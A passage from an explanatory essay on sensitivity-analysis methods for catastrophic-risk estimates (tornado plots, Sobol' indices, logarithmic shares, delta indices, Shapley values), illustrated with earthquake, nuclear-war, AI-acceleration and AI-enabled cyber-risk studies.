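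The plot is most defensible as a screening tool, used to separate inputs that need careful study from those the analyst can fix at a single value. Screening works well within a single branch. If the probability of A lay between 0.58 and 0.62, fixing it at 0.6 would change the product by about 3% at most, whatever the values of B and C. Screening is riskier when the estimate adds several branches, since an input's bar may be short only because the baseline makes another step in its branch very unlikely.

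### Trimming an earthquake model

Seismologists have tested tornado plots as a screening tool on the second Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast (UCERF2), a logic tree large enough to make screening worthwhile. Its branches represent competing modelling choices, weighted by credibility, rather than events as in an event tree. Nine uncertain choices produce 480 combinations, and four alternative equations for predicting the strength of ground shaking raise the total to 1,920. *Trimming the UCERF2 Hazard Logic Tree* (Porter, Field and Milner, 2012) examined how many of these combinations an analyst could drop without changing the estimated risk.

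Their measure of risk was the average yearly cost of repairing earthquake damage to California's wood-framed single-family houses. They calculated it for every combination of choices and got results from $0.64 billion to $2.05 billion, with a weighted mean of $1.21 billion. Most of the choices have no natural order and therefore no mean or percentiles, so the team took the combination with the median result, $1.22 billion, as the baseline and then swapped one choice at a time.

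Changing the recurrence model, which describes how the chance of an earthquake depends on the time since the last one, moved the loss by $0.57 billion. Changing the shaking equation moved it by $0.30 billion, and changing the formula that relates an earthquake's magnitude to its rupture area moved it by $0.20 billion. Most of the other choices moved it by $0.05 billion or less. The team kept every option for the three influential choices, including the settings of the recurrence model, and fixed the rest, which left 40 combinations. Their mean loss was $1.17 billion, and the standard deviation was still about 25% of the mean. When the team instead varied only the choices it had fixed, the standard deviation was 2.4% of the mean.

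The team also repeated the analysis from a slightly different starting point in the ranking, where six of the modelling choices differed. The second and third bars swapped places, but the same choices came out as important.

Porter and colleagues judged the interaction between the choices to be weak, which is probably why the method did so well. Even when factors are multiplied, adding their separate effects is nearly right for small proportional changes, since two increases of 10% raise the product by 21% rather than 20%. Adding is much less accurate for large changes, since doubling two factors quadruples the product, while adding the separate effects would only triple it. The highest loss in the earthquake model was about three times the lowest, whereas the ratio in the three-step example is 190, and ranges that wide are common in estimates of catastrophic risk.

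Later versions of the forecast allowed even more trimming. A project at the Southern California Earthquake Center (SCEC) eliminated 99.6% of the computation for the third version, while the mean rose by only 4%. Porter, Field and Milner (2017), in *Trimming a hazard logic tree with a new model-order-reduction technique*, compared the tornado plot with a probabilistic method that seemed better suited to unordered choices and kept only 60 of 57,600 combinations. The average yearly loss is a poor measure of disaster risk, so Porter, Milner and Field (2024), in *Trimming the UCERF3-TD logic tree*, used the loss expected once in 250 years and cut 172,800 combinations to as few as 15. All these tests compare a small model with a large one. They show that the discarded choices hardly affect the large model's results, which could still be wrong.

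### Inadvertent nuclear war

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses a fault tree to estimate the yearly probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, in which the United States or Russia launches nuclear missiles because it wrongly believes the other has attacked. On a typical branch, a warning system raises a false alarm, officers consider it serious enough to alert the country's leader, and the leader orders a launch before anyone discovers the mistake. The tree has separate branches for crises and calm periods, and for ordinary false alarms and nuclear terrorist attacks that look like a missile strike.

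The amount of evidence varied widely between inputs. The team had counts of American false alarms for 1977 to 1983, when each year had between 43 and 255 low-level alarms and either zero or two serious ones. For the yearly probability of a crisis, it used a triangular distribution from 0 to 0.06 with a peak at 0.02, equivalent to one Cuban Missile Crisis in 50 years. It had almost no evidence about leaders' decisions. The paper's *Appendix and Supplement* lists one relevant case from a calm period, in 1995, when Russia's leadership considered a response to a Norwegian research rocket and did not launch. For a false alarm during a crisis, the team found no relevant case and treated every launch probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

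A Monte Carlo simulation with 10,000 rounds gave a mean of 0.02 a year and a median of 0.009. The middle 90% of the results ran from 0.0002 to 0.07, a factor of 350. History is only a weak check on these figures. The team calculated that 37 years without an inadvertent war would justify rejecting a mean above 0.08 a year, but not a mean of 0.02.

Barrett and colleagues varied one input by itself, scaling the rate of ordinary false alarms down from its historical level towards zero. The risk fell less than proportionally because the model used the number of past alarms that officers had not reported to the leader to estimate the probability that they would report a serious one. Fewer alarms meant less evidence of the officers' caution, which raised the estimate. Varying one input by itself is good at exposing hidden links like this in a model.

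To rank the inputs, however, the team used the full simulation rather than a tornado plot. For each input, it ranked the 10,000 sampled values and the resulting estimates, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of ranks, ignoring its sign. A correlation near 1 means the estimate almost always rises, or almost always falls, as the input rises. In the three-step example, this method gives 0.87 for C, 0.44 for B and 0.22 for A, the same order as the tornado plot. Because all the inputs vary at the same time, the ranking does not depend on a baseline, but it ignores how far apart the estimates are.

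The most important inputs included the time leaders have to decide, the number of serious false alarms, whether the apparent attack comes from land or a submarine, and the probability that leaders launch. The probability of nuclear terrorism mattered little, even though the team was very unsure of it. Terrorist attacks caused the model's gravest alarms at a median rate of 0.0006 a year, compared with 0.01 for ordinary causes, so even large changes in the probability of an attack barely affected the total.

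The high rank of the launch decisions is harder to interpret, because the team had no data on them and so used the widest range a probability can have, 0 to 1. If experts had persuaded the team to use a range of 0 to 0.1 for launches in a crisis, the mean of that input would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.05. The risk from crises, about half of the total, would then have fallen roughly tenfold.

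## Variance shares and interactions

Variance decomposition covers the cases that a tornado plot leaves out, where several inputs change together. It measures an input's importance by how much the variance of the estimate would shrink, on average, if the input's true value were known.

Suppose the expert in the three-step example pays for research that will reveal the probability of C. She does not know whether the answer will be 0.02 or 0.38, but she can work out what each answer would do to her estimate while A and B stay as uncertain as before:

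| Probability of C | Mean of the estimate | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 0.0360 | 0.00247 |
| 0.02 | 0.0036 | 0.00001 |
| 0.38 | 0.0684 | 0.00283 |

The two answers are equally likely, so she expects a variance of about 0.00142 after the research, which is 43% less than before. This 43% is C's variance share, and it averages two very different results. If the answer is 0.02, nearly all the variance disappears, but if it is 0.38, the variance rises by 15%, because her uncertainty about A and B is then multiplied by a larger number.

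### The law of total variance

The expected reduction, from 0.00247 to 0.00142, is 0.00105. The column of means gives the same number. Both possible means lie 0.0324 away from 0.036, so their variance is 0.0324² = 0.00105. The two calculations always agree because of the law of total variance. In words, the variance of a quantity Y equals the average variance that would remain after learning X, plus the variance of the mean that Y would then have. In symbols, with E for the mean:

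Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | X)] + Var(E[Y | X])

Yi, Wang and Taflanidis, in *Global Sensitivity Analysis*, an engineering text, prove the law from the definition of variance as the mean of the square minus the square of the mean:

```
Var(Y) = E[Y²] − (E[Y])²
       = E[ E[Y² | X] ] − (E[ E[Y | X] ])²
       = E[ Var(Y | X) + (E[Y | X])² ] − (E[ E[Y | X] ])²
       = E[ Var(Y | X) ] + Var( E[Y | X] )
```

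The second line uses the fact that the conditional means average to the overall mean. The third replaces the mean square of Y given X with the conditional variance plus the square of the conditional mean. The terms containing E[Y | X] are then the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, which is the variance of E[Y | X].

### First-order and total-order indices

The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol′ turned the last term of the law into an index in 1990. The first-order index of an input X is the share of the variance that learning X alone would remove on average:

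S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

In the three-step example, an input's first-order index is proportional to the square of the length of its bar in the tornado plot. Each input has two equally likely values, so the ends of its bar are the two conditional means, and their variance is the square of half the bar's length. C's bar is 2.7 times as long as A's, so its index is about 7.3 (2.7²) times as large.

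The total-order index, which Homma and Saltelli developed in 1996, starts from the opposite situation. Someone has learned every input except X, and the index is the share of the variance that still remains on average:

T = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X)] / Var(Y)

If the expert knew A and B but not C, the remaining variance would be the square of A × B, times C's own variance of 0.0324. That is 0.00005 if A and B are both low and 0.0052 if both are high. The average over all four combinations is 0.00168, or 68% of the original variance. This 68% is C's total-order index, which is well above its first-order index of 43%.

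### A formula for products

When the estimate is a single product of independent inputs, both indices depend only on the inputs' coefficients of variation (standard deviation divided by mean). These are 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.33 for A, 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.67 for B and 0.18 / 0.2 = 0.9 for C.

Write v for the coefficient of variation and M for the mean of the product. The mean of an input's square is its squared mean plus its variance, which equals its squared mean times (1 + v²). Because the inputs are independent, the mean of the squared product is the product of these terms, M² × (1 + v₁²)(1 + v₂²)…(1 + vₙ²). Subtracting M² gives the variance:

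Var(Y) = M² × [(1 + v₁²)(1 + v₂²)…(1 + vₙ²) − 1]

If someone learns input i, the mean of the product becomes that input's value times the means of all the others. The variance of this conditional mean is M² × vᵢ². Dividing it by the total variance cancels M² and leaves the first-order index:

Sᵢ = vᵢ² / [(1 + v₁²)(1 + v₂²)…(1 + vₙ²) − 1]

Owen, Dick and Chen (2013), in *Higher order Sobol' indices*, derive the variance components of a product in the same way and conclude that the coefficients of variation determine the importance of each input. In the three-step example, the squared coefficients are 0.111, 0.444 and 0.81, and the denominator is 1.111 × 1.444 × 1.81 − 1 = 1.905. The total-order index has the same denominator, but its numerator is vᵢ² times the product of (1 + vⱼ²) over all other inputs j.

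| Input | Squared coefficient of variation | First-order index | Total-order index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.111 | 6% | 15% |
| B | 0.444 | 23% | 47% |
| C | 0.810 | 43% | 68% |

A and B have the same standard deviation, but B's first-order index is four times as large because its mean is half of A's. An error of 0.2 in a probability of 0.3 changes the product more than the same error in a probability of 0.6.

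### What interaction means

The first-order indices add up to only 72%. The other 28% is interaction, variance that arises from inputs jointly and belongs to none of them alone. The formula also divides this part. The share of any group of inputs is the product of their squared coefficients of variation, divided by the same 1.905:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| A alone | 5.8% |
| B alone | 23.3% |
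| C alone | 42.5% |
| A with B | 2.6% |
| A with C | 4.7% |
| B with C | 18.9% |
| A with B and C | 2.1% |

Most of the interaction is between B and C. If the probability of C is 0.02, raising B from 0.1 to 0.5 adds 0.005 to the mean estimate. If the probability of C is 0.38, the same change in B adds 0.091. The effect of B therefore depends on C and can't be summarized in a single number.

Learning both B and C would remove 23% + 43% + 19% = 85% of the variance on average, compared with 66% if their separate effects added up. Research into B alone looks about half as useful as research into C alone, but once C is known, research into B would remove another 42% of the original variance on average.

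Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, gives the example of two chemical elements with small separate effects and a large joint effect. This pattern would indicate that compounds containing both elements are important, but a ranking by first-order indices alone would put both near the bottom.

An input's total-order index is its own share plus the shares of all interactions that involve it. The interaction between B and C therefore counts towards both B's index and C's, and the three-way interaction counts three times. This is why the total-order indices add up to 130%. They add up to 100% only if the model has no interactions.

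The total-order index is the one to check before fixing an input at a single value. Sobol′ proved that fixing an input produces a mean squared error of at least its total-order index times the output variance, whatever value the analyst chooses. Fixing A at its mean of 0.6 gives the minimum error, 15% of the variance, while fixing it at 0.4 or 0.8 doubles the error to about 30%. An analyst who fixed A because its first-order index was only 6% would introduce more error than expected.

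Analysts who want a chart that adds up to 100% can use a bar with a separate segment for interaction. Rescaling the indices instead would mislead readers. Dividing the first-order indices by their sum would give 8% for A, 33% for B and 59% for C. A reader would conclude that learning the value of C removes 59% of the variance, when the correct figure is 43%, and would see no sign that the inputs interact. Rescaling the total-order indices gives 12%, 36% and 52%, which don't measure the reduction in variance expected from learning any of the inputs.

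### Longer branches

Interaction grows quickly with the number of steps. Suppose every step in a branch has a squared coefficient of variation of 0.5, for example a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.21:

| Steps in the branch | First-order index of each | Total-order index of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 21% | 47% | 37% |
| 6 | 5% | 37% | 71% |
| 10 | 1% | 34% | 91% |

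With ten such steps, learning any one of them exactly would remove less than 1% of the variance on average, although each is involved in a third of it. A chart rescaled to 100% would show each step at 10%, making its individual contribution look larger than it is. In long chains of very uncertain judgements, there may be no input that accounts for much of the variance by itself.

Having many steps is not enough to make the interaction share large. If each of the ten steps had a coefficient of variation of only 0.1, interaction would account for 4% of the variance. Sobol′ tested the indices on a product of eight factors, two of which varied a lot and six very little. The first-order indices were 0.329 for each of the two and 0.021 for each of the six, which leaves about 22% for interaction.

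When an estimate adds several branches that share no inputs, their variances also add, and inputs in different branches do not interact. Adding a second branch with the same variance as the three-step example would halve every share in the first branch. If an input, such as the probability of a crisis, appears in more than one branch, the product formula no longer works for the whole estimate, and the analyst usually turns to simulation.

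### Estimating the indices by simulation

The obvious method is to fix one input at a random value, simulate all the others many times, record the mean, and repeat this for many values of the input. Yi and colleagues calculate that it takes d × N² runs of the model for d inputs and N draws at each level. Six inputs and 1,000 draws would need six million runs. The pick-freeze design needs only (d + 2) × N, or 8,000 runs, and yields both indices for every input. For C, it works as follows:

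1. Draw N complete sets of inputs, then N more independently of them, and calculate the estimate for every set in both lists.
2. Make a hybrid list by copying the first list but taking the values of C from the second. Calculate its estimates too.
3. Compare the hybrid list with the second list. Matching sets share their value of C and nothing else, and the covariance of their estimates approximates Var(E[Y | C]). Dividing by the total variance gives the first-order index.
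4. Compare the hybrid list with the first list. Matching sets share everything except C. Half the mean squared difference between their estimates approximates the variance that remains when only C is unknown, which gives the total-order index.

The covariance of two quantities is the mean of their product minus the product of their means. When C is fixed, the two estimates in step 3 are independent and both have mean E[Y | C], so their product has mean E[Y | C]². Averaging this over C and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives their covariance, which is the variance of E[Y | C]. Sobol′ thought the definition of the indices was more or less evident and that the main breakthrough was a method of this kind, which needs only the model's outputs.

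Small indices are harder to estimate because the method subtracts two nearly equal numbers. For A, the mean product is 0.00144 and the squared mean is 0.001296. Their difference is 0.000144, so a 5% error in the mean product would change A's index by half. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation*, note this weakness of the classical pick-freeze formula and describe an alternative by Owen that works better for indices below about 0.1. *Statistical inference for Sobol pick freeze Monte Carlo method* (2013) gives a central limit theorem for the estimates, which analysts can use to calculate confidence intervals. Without these intervals, a ranking of several inputs whose indices are only 1% or 2% is unreliable.

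### What independence contributes

The law of total variance holds even when the inputs are dependent, and the first-order index still measures an expected reduction in variance. But only independence guarantees that the separate shares and the interactions add up to 100%. If the probabilities of A and B were always high or low together, learning one would reveal the other, and both first-order indices would count the same variance. The first-order indices of correlated inputs can therefore add up to more than 1.

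The product formula also assumes independence, because it multiplies means. The basic pick-freeze design does too, because if C could be high only when B was high, a hybrid list would contain combinations that the expert considers impossible.

MUCM's *Discussion* of variance-based sensitivity analysis, part of a toolkit for users of computer models, acknowledges that analysts often work with independent inputs partly because it is much easier to specify the uncertainty in each one separately. That convenience is a poor reason to assume that one expert's estimates are independent, because an expert who is too pessimistic about one step may also be too pessimistic about the next.

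### Could AI research accelerate itself?

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Karthik Tadepalli, 2026) examines whether AI systems, which already help to develop their successors, could make AI progress accelerate indefinitely without more computing hardware or more human researchers. It uses first-order indices to find which missing measurement matters most to this disputed question. The paper forecasts AI progress, not catastrophe, and its ranges come from published research rather than a panel of experts. But as with many catastrophes, the outcome occurs only if several uncertain conditions hold together.

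The model has two such conditions. One concerns efficiency, the amount of research that AI can do with a given amount of computing on tasks it can already perform. The other concerns capability, the share of research tasks that it can perform at all. Each condition compares a rate of progress with the growth in research effort behind it, and holds if the resulting return is greater than 1:

Efficiency return = efficiency growth / research labour growth

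Capability return = (tail index × software share × time-horizon growth) / ((1 − substitution elasticity) × research labour growth)

If efficiency grows too slowly, there is too little AI labour to sustain the acceleration. If capability grows too slowly, the tasks that only humans can do hold everything up. The formulas contain six inputs:

| Input | Meaning | Baseline | Range | First-order index |
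|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth | Yearly growth in what AI achieves per unit of computing on a fixed task | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | 0.45 |
| Research labour growth | Yearly growth in staff at leading AI companies | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | 0.11 |
| Tail index | How quickly the amount of research work falls off as tasks get longer | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | 0.02 |
| Substitution elasticity | How easily more output on one task makes up for less on another | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 0.02 |
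| Software share | Part of time-horizon growth due to better software rather than more computing | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | 0.01 |
| Time-horizon growth | Yearly growth in the length of task that AI completes half the time | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | 0.00 |

The growth rates are in logarithmic units, so a rate of 0.92 means efficiency multiplies by about 2.5 each year. At the baseline values, the efficiency return is 1.07, which is barely enough, and the capability return is about 3.5.

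Tadepalli drew the six inputs independently 200,000 times. The efficiency return exceeded 1 in 56% of the draws and the capability return in 85%. Both exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws, which Tadepalli does not offer as the probability of an acceleration.

This analysis uses the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, recorded as 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Reliability engineers treat structural failure the same way, as *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (2024) describes. The outcome's mean, p, is the share of draws in which it occurs, and its variance is p × (1 − p), here 0.49 × 0.51 = 0.25.

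An index of 0.45 for efficiency growth means that the share of "yes" draws varies greatly with this input. The variance of that share across possible values of efficiency growth is 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.11, so its standard deviation is about 34 percentage points. The share was 0% among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and 85% among the fifth with the fastest.

Learning the other five inputs together would remove 24% of the variance. Efficiency growth alone accounts for 45%, so the remaining 31% is interaction between efficiency growth and the other five. The individual indices of those five add up to only 16%, so the other 8% of their 24% is interaction among them. In total, 39% of the variance comes from interactions and can't be attributed to any single input.

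This much interaction is normal for an outcome of this kind. Owen and colleagues point out that we should expect important interactions when a function takes its high value only if every input falls in the right interval. The other inputs cannot change the outcome if efficiency grows very slowly, but they can determine it if efficiency grows fast.

Efficiency growth has a total-order index of 1 − 0.24 = 0.76, so it ranks far ahead on either measure. Within the model, this is good support for Tadepalli's conclusion that better data on efficiency should come first. Better data would not settle the question, however, since on average 55% of the variance would remain even if efficiency growth were known exactly.

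The range for efficiency growth may be too narrow. Tadepalli combined four published estimates, 1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09, giving half the weight to 1.17, the only one based on the cost of running AI models rather than training them. The method averages both the estimates and their uncertainties, so disagreement between the sources does not widen the result, and 0.09 falls far outside the final range. If that estimate were right, the efficiency return would be about 0.1 and the acceleration could not happen in this model. Drawing from all four distributions in proportion to their weights would have included this possibility and probably made efficiency growth look even more important.

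The independence assumption is also questionable. Tadepalli justifies it by noting that the data come from unrelated sources, but faster software progress would plausibly raise both efficiency growth and the software share. More seriously, the model omits the computing needed for experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. The decomposition therefore gives that input no share of the variance, however uncertain it is.

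### When a variance share can be trusted

The ranges have to reflect how unsure the experts actually are. If overconfident experts set C's two values too close together, at 0.15 and 0.25, C's first-order index would fall from 43% to 9% and B's would rise from 23% to 63%, so research money would go to the wrong step.

First-order indices can also account for unlikely values. When C had a 5% chance of being 0.96 and was otherwise 0.16, a tornado plot based on percentiles did not show the higher value at all, but C's first-order index would be 42%, almost the same as in the original example. The index can reflect the 5% possibility only if the expert mentions it.

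An analyst can report a first-order index alone only if interactions are small. Otherwise, the analyst should also report the total-order index and the size of the interactions. The inputs should be independent, and if they are not, the analyst should model their dependence and explain what the shares then mean. The index measures a share of the variance in the model's output only, so an input with a 43% share does not necessarily account for 43% of everything the expert does not know about the catastrophe.

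Variance must also be a good measure of the uncertainty readers care about. Sobol′ indices describe fluctuations around the mean, and *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026), a paper on estimating sensitivity from ranks, calls the indices less appropriate for someone interested in the median or the tail.

In the three-step example, the combination in which all three probabilities are high produces 68% of the variance, although it has only a one-in-eight chance of occurring. The tenfold difference between 0.0008 and 0.008 contributes almost nothing. An expert who cares about tenfold differences would do better to measure the spread on a logarithmic scale, which gives different variance shares.

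## How the choice of scale and measure changes the ranking

As the three-step example showed, variance depends mostly on the largest values an estimate can take. If the smallest of the eight products were one in a million instead of 0.0008, the variance would rise by only 0.3%. Variance may suit someone who wants to predict deaths, because expected deaths are proportional to the probability, but it is little help in judging whether the risk is nearer to one in a thousand or one in a million.

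Risk analysts have long disagreed about which measure of uncertainty importance to use. In *A Robust Measure of Uncertainty Importance*, Iman and Hora (1990) compared three measures of how much an event in a fault tree adds to the uncertainty of the final result. All three, including the expected reduction in variance, had advantages and disadvantages. In *A New Uncertainty Importance Measure*, Borgonovo (2012) points out that variance is a sufficient description of uncertainty only when the quantity is normally distributed or the decision-maker's preferences have a particular quadratic form. A product of very uncertain probabilities is usually too skewed to be normal.

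The largest values also make variance hard to estimate. In *Improvement of the Reliability and Robustness of Variance-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, Becker (2014) simulated the radiation dose from a hypothetical store of nuclear waste 3,000 times. The 25 highest doses, fewer than 1% of the runs, accounted for half the variance. A ranking that depends heavily on 25 runs could easily change with a new random sample.

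### Logarithmic shares

One remedy is to analyse the logarithm of the estimate. Logarithms turn a product into a sum:

ln(A × B × C) = ln A + ln B + ln C

The variances of independent quantities add up, so an input's logarithmic share is the variance of its own logarithm divided by the total. The shares of a single branch add up to 100%, with nothing left over for interaction. For an input with two equally likely values, the variance of the logarithm is the square of half the logarithm of their ratio:

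| Input | High value / low value | Variance of logarithm | Logarithmic share | Ordinary first-order index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.12 | 4% | 6% |
| B | 5 | 0.65 | 22% | 23% |
| C | 19 | 2.17 | 74% | 43% |

The order is the same, but C is now far ahead. The interaction has disappeared because a fivefold increase in B has the same effect on the logarithmic scale whether C is high or low. Learning C also removes 74% of the logarithmic variance whatever its value, whereas on the ordinary scale, learning that C was high increased the variance.

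The logarithmic scale is simpler, but it measures spread around 0.011, the geometric mean of the eight products, rather than around 0.036, the probability the expert should give. Logarithms also do not simplify sums, so an estimate with several branches has interactions on either scale.

Plischke (2013), in *Transformations and Invariance in Global Sensitivity Analysis*, uses a product of two skewed factors to show how much results on the ordinary and logarithmic scales can differ. On the ordinary scale, the factors' first-order indices are 1% and 36%, and their total-order indices are 64% and 99%. On the logarithmic scale, their shares are 20% and 80%. Simulated estimates converged for the logarithmic indices but not for the ordinary ones. But Plischke warns that the logarithmic results "do not readily translate back" to the original scale, so an analyst cannot use them as a more stable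 estimate of the ordinary indices.

### When the least important step becomes the most important

The ranking can also differ between the two scales. Suppose step A now depends on whether a disputed mechanism works. The expert is 90% confident that it does. The probability of A is 0.9 if the mechanism works and 0.001 if it does not. B and C are unchanged.

| Input | Ordinary first-order index | Logarithmic share |
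|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 60% |
| B | 23% | 9% |
| C | 43% | 31% |

A ranks last on one scale and first on the other, and both calculations are correct. If the expert learns A, there is a 90% chance that her mean estimate will rise from 0.049 to 0.054 and a 10% chance that it will fall to 0.00006.

The ordinary index measures how much closer learning A would bring her to the right probability, in percentage points. It is small because the standard deviation would fall only from 6.7 points to 6.5. The logarithmic share measures how much better she would know the order of magnitude. It is much larger because one standard deviation on the logarithmic scale would fall from a factor of 14 to a factor of 5.

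However, the 60% figure is sensitive to the choice of 0.001, and few experts could confidently explain why they chose that value over 0.01 or 0.000001. Becker objects to plain logarithms because they give a thousandfold change the same weight whether it happens near the legal dose limit or far below any dose that matters, and because they cannot handle a value of zero. Becker instead chooses a threshold, a, that separates low results from high ones, and analyses log₂(1 + Y/a) rather than Y. This behaves like a logarithm well above the threshold but brings all values well below it close to zero, so the differences between them hardly count.

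The table shows A's share on each scale for different versions of its lower value, with the threshold set at an estimate of one in 1,000:

| Lower value of A | Ordinary | Logarithmic | With threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6% | 39% | 23% |
| 0.001 | 6% | 60% | 27% |
| 0.000001 | 6% | 86% | 28% |
| 0 | 6% | undefined | 28% |

The threshold makes A's share much less sensitive to a number nobody can judge. Choosing the threshold also takes judgement, but people can sensibly discuss the probability below which they would stop caring how small the risk is.

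The same kind of reversal occurs in realistic models. In Becker's second waste store, the rate at which the sealed waste chamber closes up mostly ranked first on the ordinary indices, with a maximum of 0.2. After transformation, the initial permeability of a seal ranked first, with a maximum between 0.3 and 0.38. Like the new version of A, the permeability acts as a switch. It largely determines when the seal fails, and failure typically changes the dose by two or three orders of magnitude.

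### Borgonovo's delta index

Instead of choosing a scale, an analyst can compare whole distributions. Borgonovo's delta index measures how much the distribution of the estimate is expected to change when one input becomes known. The analyst draws the distribution of the estimate twice, once with every input uncertain and once with X fixed at a possible value, and measures the area between the two curves. Averaging this area over the possible values of X and halving it gives the index:

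δ = ½ × E[ ∫ | f(y) − f(y | X) | dy ]

Here f(y) is the density of the estimate and f(y | X) is its density once X is known. Delta is 0 if the estimate is independent of the input, and it never exceeds 1. It remains well defined when inputs are correlated. Replacing the estimate by its logarithm leaves delta unchanged, because the change of scale affects both densities in the same way. Borgonovo, Tarantola and colleagues (2014), in *Transformations and invariance in the sensitivity analysis of computer experiments*, note that measures without this invariance may give misleading results on transformed data.

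Delta's independence from scale is also its main weakness. *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent sensitivity measures for reliability analysis* (2019) extends the index to discrete quantities, for which the area becomes a sum of differences between probabilities. In the original three-step example, learning A rules out four of the eight products and doubles the probability of the other four from 1/8 to 1/4. The eight changes of 1/8 add up to 1, and delta is half that sum, or 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.5 for B and C, even though C changes the estimate nineteenfold and A only doubles it. Smooth distributions would overlap and probably break the tie, but delta would still not reflect distance wherever the curves did not overlap.

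With the new version of A, A's delta falls to 0.18, while those of B and C stay at 0.5. Learning A has a 90% chance of barely changing the distribution (by 0.1) and a 10% chance of changing it almost completely (by 0.9). The larger change occurs when the estimate falls almost a thousandfold, but a tenfold fall would also give 0.9, as long as none of the products coincided.

Borgonovo tried the delta index on a small reactor-style risk model that adds ten products of three inputs each. Delta and the total-order index ranked the same four of the seven inputs lowest but differed at the top. Delta ranked input 6 first (0.20) and input 2 third (0.17), while the total-order index ranked input 2 first. The measures are therefore safer for discarding unimportant inputs than for identifying the most important one.

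A common way to estimate delta is to divide a scatterplot of input against estimate into a grid and measure how unevenly the points fill it. Lo Piano, Lachi and colleagues (2026) show in *An Adjusted Ersatz Discrepancy for Global Sensitivity Analysis* that if the grid has about as many cells as points, even an input with no influence gets a value of about 0.37, because chance alone leaves 37% of the cells empty. Their correction, which fills in isolated empty cells, reduces that value to about 0.05.

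### Shapley values

Unlike first-order and total-order indices, Shapley values add up to 100% even when inputs interact. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members.

In the three-step example, C's Shapley value is 55%. This is the average share of the variance that learning C removes, across the six orders in which the three inputs can be learned. Learning C removes 43% of the variance if it comes first (two orders), 47% if it comes after A alone (one order), 61% if it comes after B alone (one order) and 68% if it comes last (two orders). The Shapley values of B and A are 35% and 10%.

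*On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) lists four attractive properties of the Shapley division of variance. The shares add up to the total variance; inputs that contribute equally get equal shares; an input that never contributes gets nothing; and if two quantities being divided are added, each input's shares of them are added too. Shapley proved that no other division has all four. When inputs are independent, the method splits each interaction equally among the inputs involved, so each input's Shapley value lies between its first-order and total-order indices.

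The method also works for correlated inputs and never produces a negative share. However, it can give credit to inputs that do not appear in the formula. Owen and Prieur describe a case in which the result depends on only one input, but a second, perfectly correlated input receives half the variance. This split is reasonable as a measure of what one could learn from each input, but misleading as an account of what causes the result. The calculation can also require a lot of computation because it involves every non-empty subset of the inputs, or 1,023 subsets for ten inputs. *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* offers a simulation method that approximates the shares with less computation.

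Unlike rescaled indices, Shapley values can fairly be shown as a pie chart, but they are less useful for planning research. C's Shapley value is 55%, whereas studying C alone is expected to reduce the variance by 43%, and 68% of the variance would remain if only C were unknown. The logarithm of a single branch has no interaction variance to share out, so all three measures give the same 4%, 22% and 74%.

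### Explaining a rise in risk

Analysts also use Shapley values to explain why an estimate has changed. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) stress in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence* that the same formula can divide either the difference between two results or the variance of one, and that the analyst has to decide which insight they want.

Suppose the three-step estimate used to be 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.012. A new technology has since doubled the mean probability of A to 0.6 and raised that of B by half, to 0.3, tripling the estimate to 0.036. In plain probabilities, the change in A adds 0.012 if it comes before the change in B and 0.018 if it comes after. On a logarithmic scale the order does not matter, because doubling A doubles the product either way. A's share of the rise is ln 2 / ln 3 = 63%, and B's is ln 1.5 / ln 3 = 37%. C has no share of the rise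 because it did not change, but it accounts for 74% of the logarithmic uncertainty about the current estimate, so confusing the two kinds of share would lead to the wrong conclusion about C.

SaferAI's 2025 study of cyber risk, which took most of its estimates from a language model, reports both kinds. For each of nine attack scenarios, Murray and colleagues calculated expected yearly losses from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the probability of success and the damage per success. They compared a baseline without AI against two cases, one with the best AI available at the time and one with AI that could reliably solve every task in the chosen tests.

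To attribute the change in risk, one study applied Shapley values to the logarithm of the product of the factors. Each factor's contribution is then the logarithm of the ratio of its new mean to its old mean. The study expressed each contribution as a percentage of the sum of their absolute values. No factor dominated across the nine scenarios, and the same factor was often crucial in one and unimportant, or even negative, in another. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

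These percentages don't show how large the change in risk was. If one factor doubled and another halved, their contributions would be +50% and −50%, even though the risk had not changed. The negative contributions are also suspect. Estimated risk fell in two of the nine scenarios when attackers had the AI available at the time. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model, which often replaced wide, skewed baseline ranges with narrower, more symmetrical ones. Narrowing a skewed range lowers its mean even if the best guess stays the same, so some of the apparent falls in risk may be changes in how the uncertainty was expressed.

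Murray and colleagues used delta indices to analyse the uncertainty. This was a sensible choice because delta indices allow for correlated factors. Each simulated set of factors came from a single expert, real or simulated, and an expert who gives high values for one factor may give high values for another, so the factors can be correlated in the combined sample. Knowing any one factor was not enough to explain the distribution of total risk, and Murray and colleagues conclude that all four contribute similarly to the uncertainty.

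The second claim is weaker than it looks, because delta makes inputs appear more alike than variance shares do. If the logarithm of the risk is roughly normal and an input's share of its variance is small, delta is close to the square root of that share, divided by π. Shares of 1% and 9% correspond to deltas of about 0.03 and 0.10, so a ninefold difference in variance share becomes a threefold difference in delta. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative, and the absence of a dominant factor is best read as a reason to analyse each scenario separately.

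### Choosing a measure

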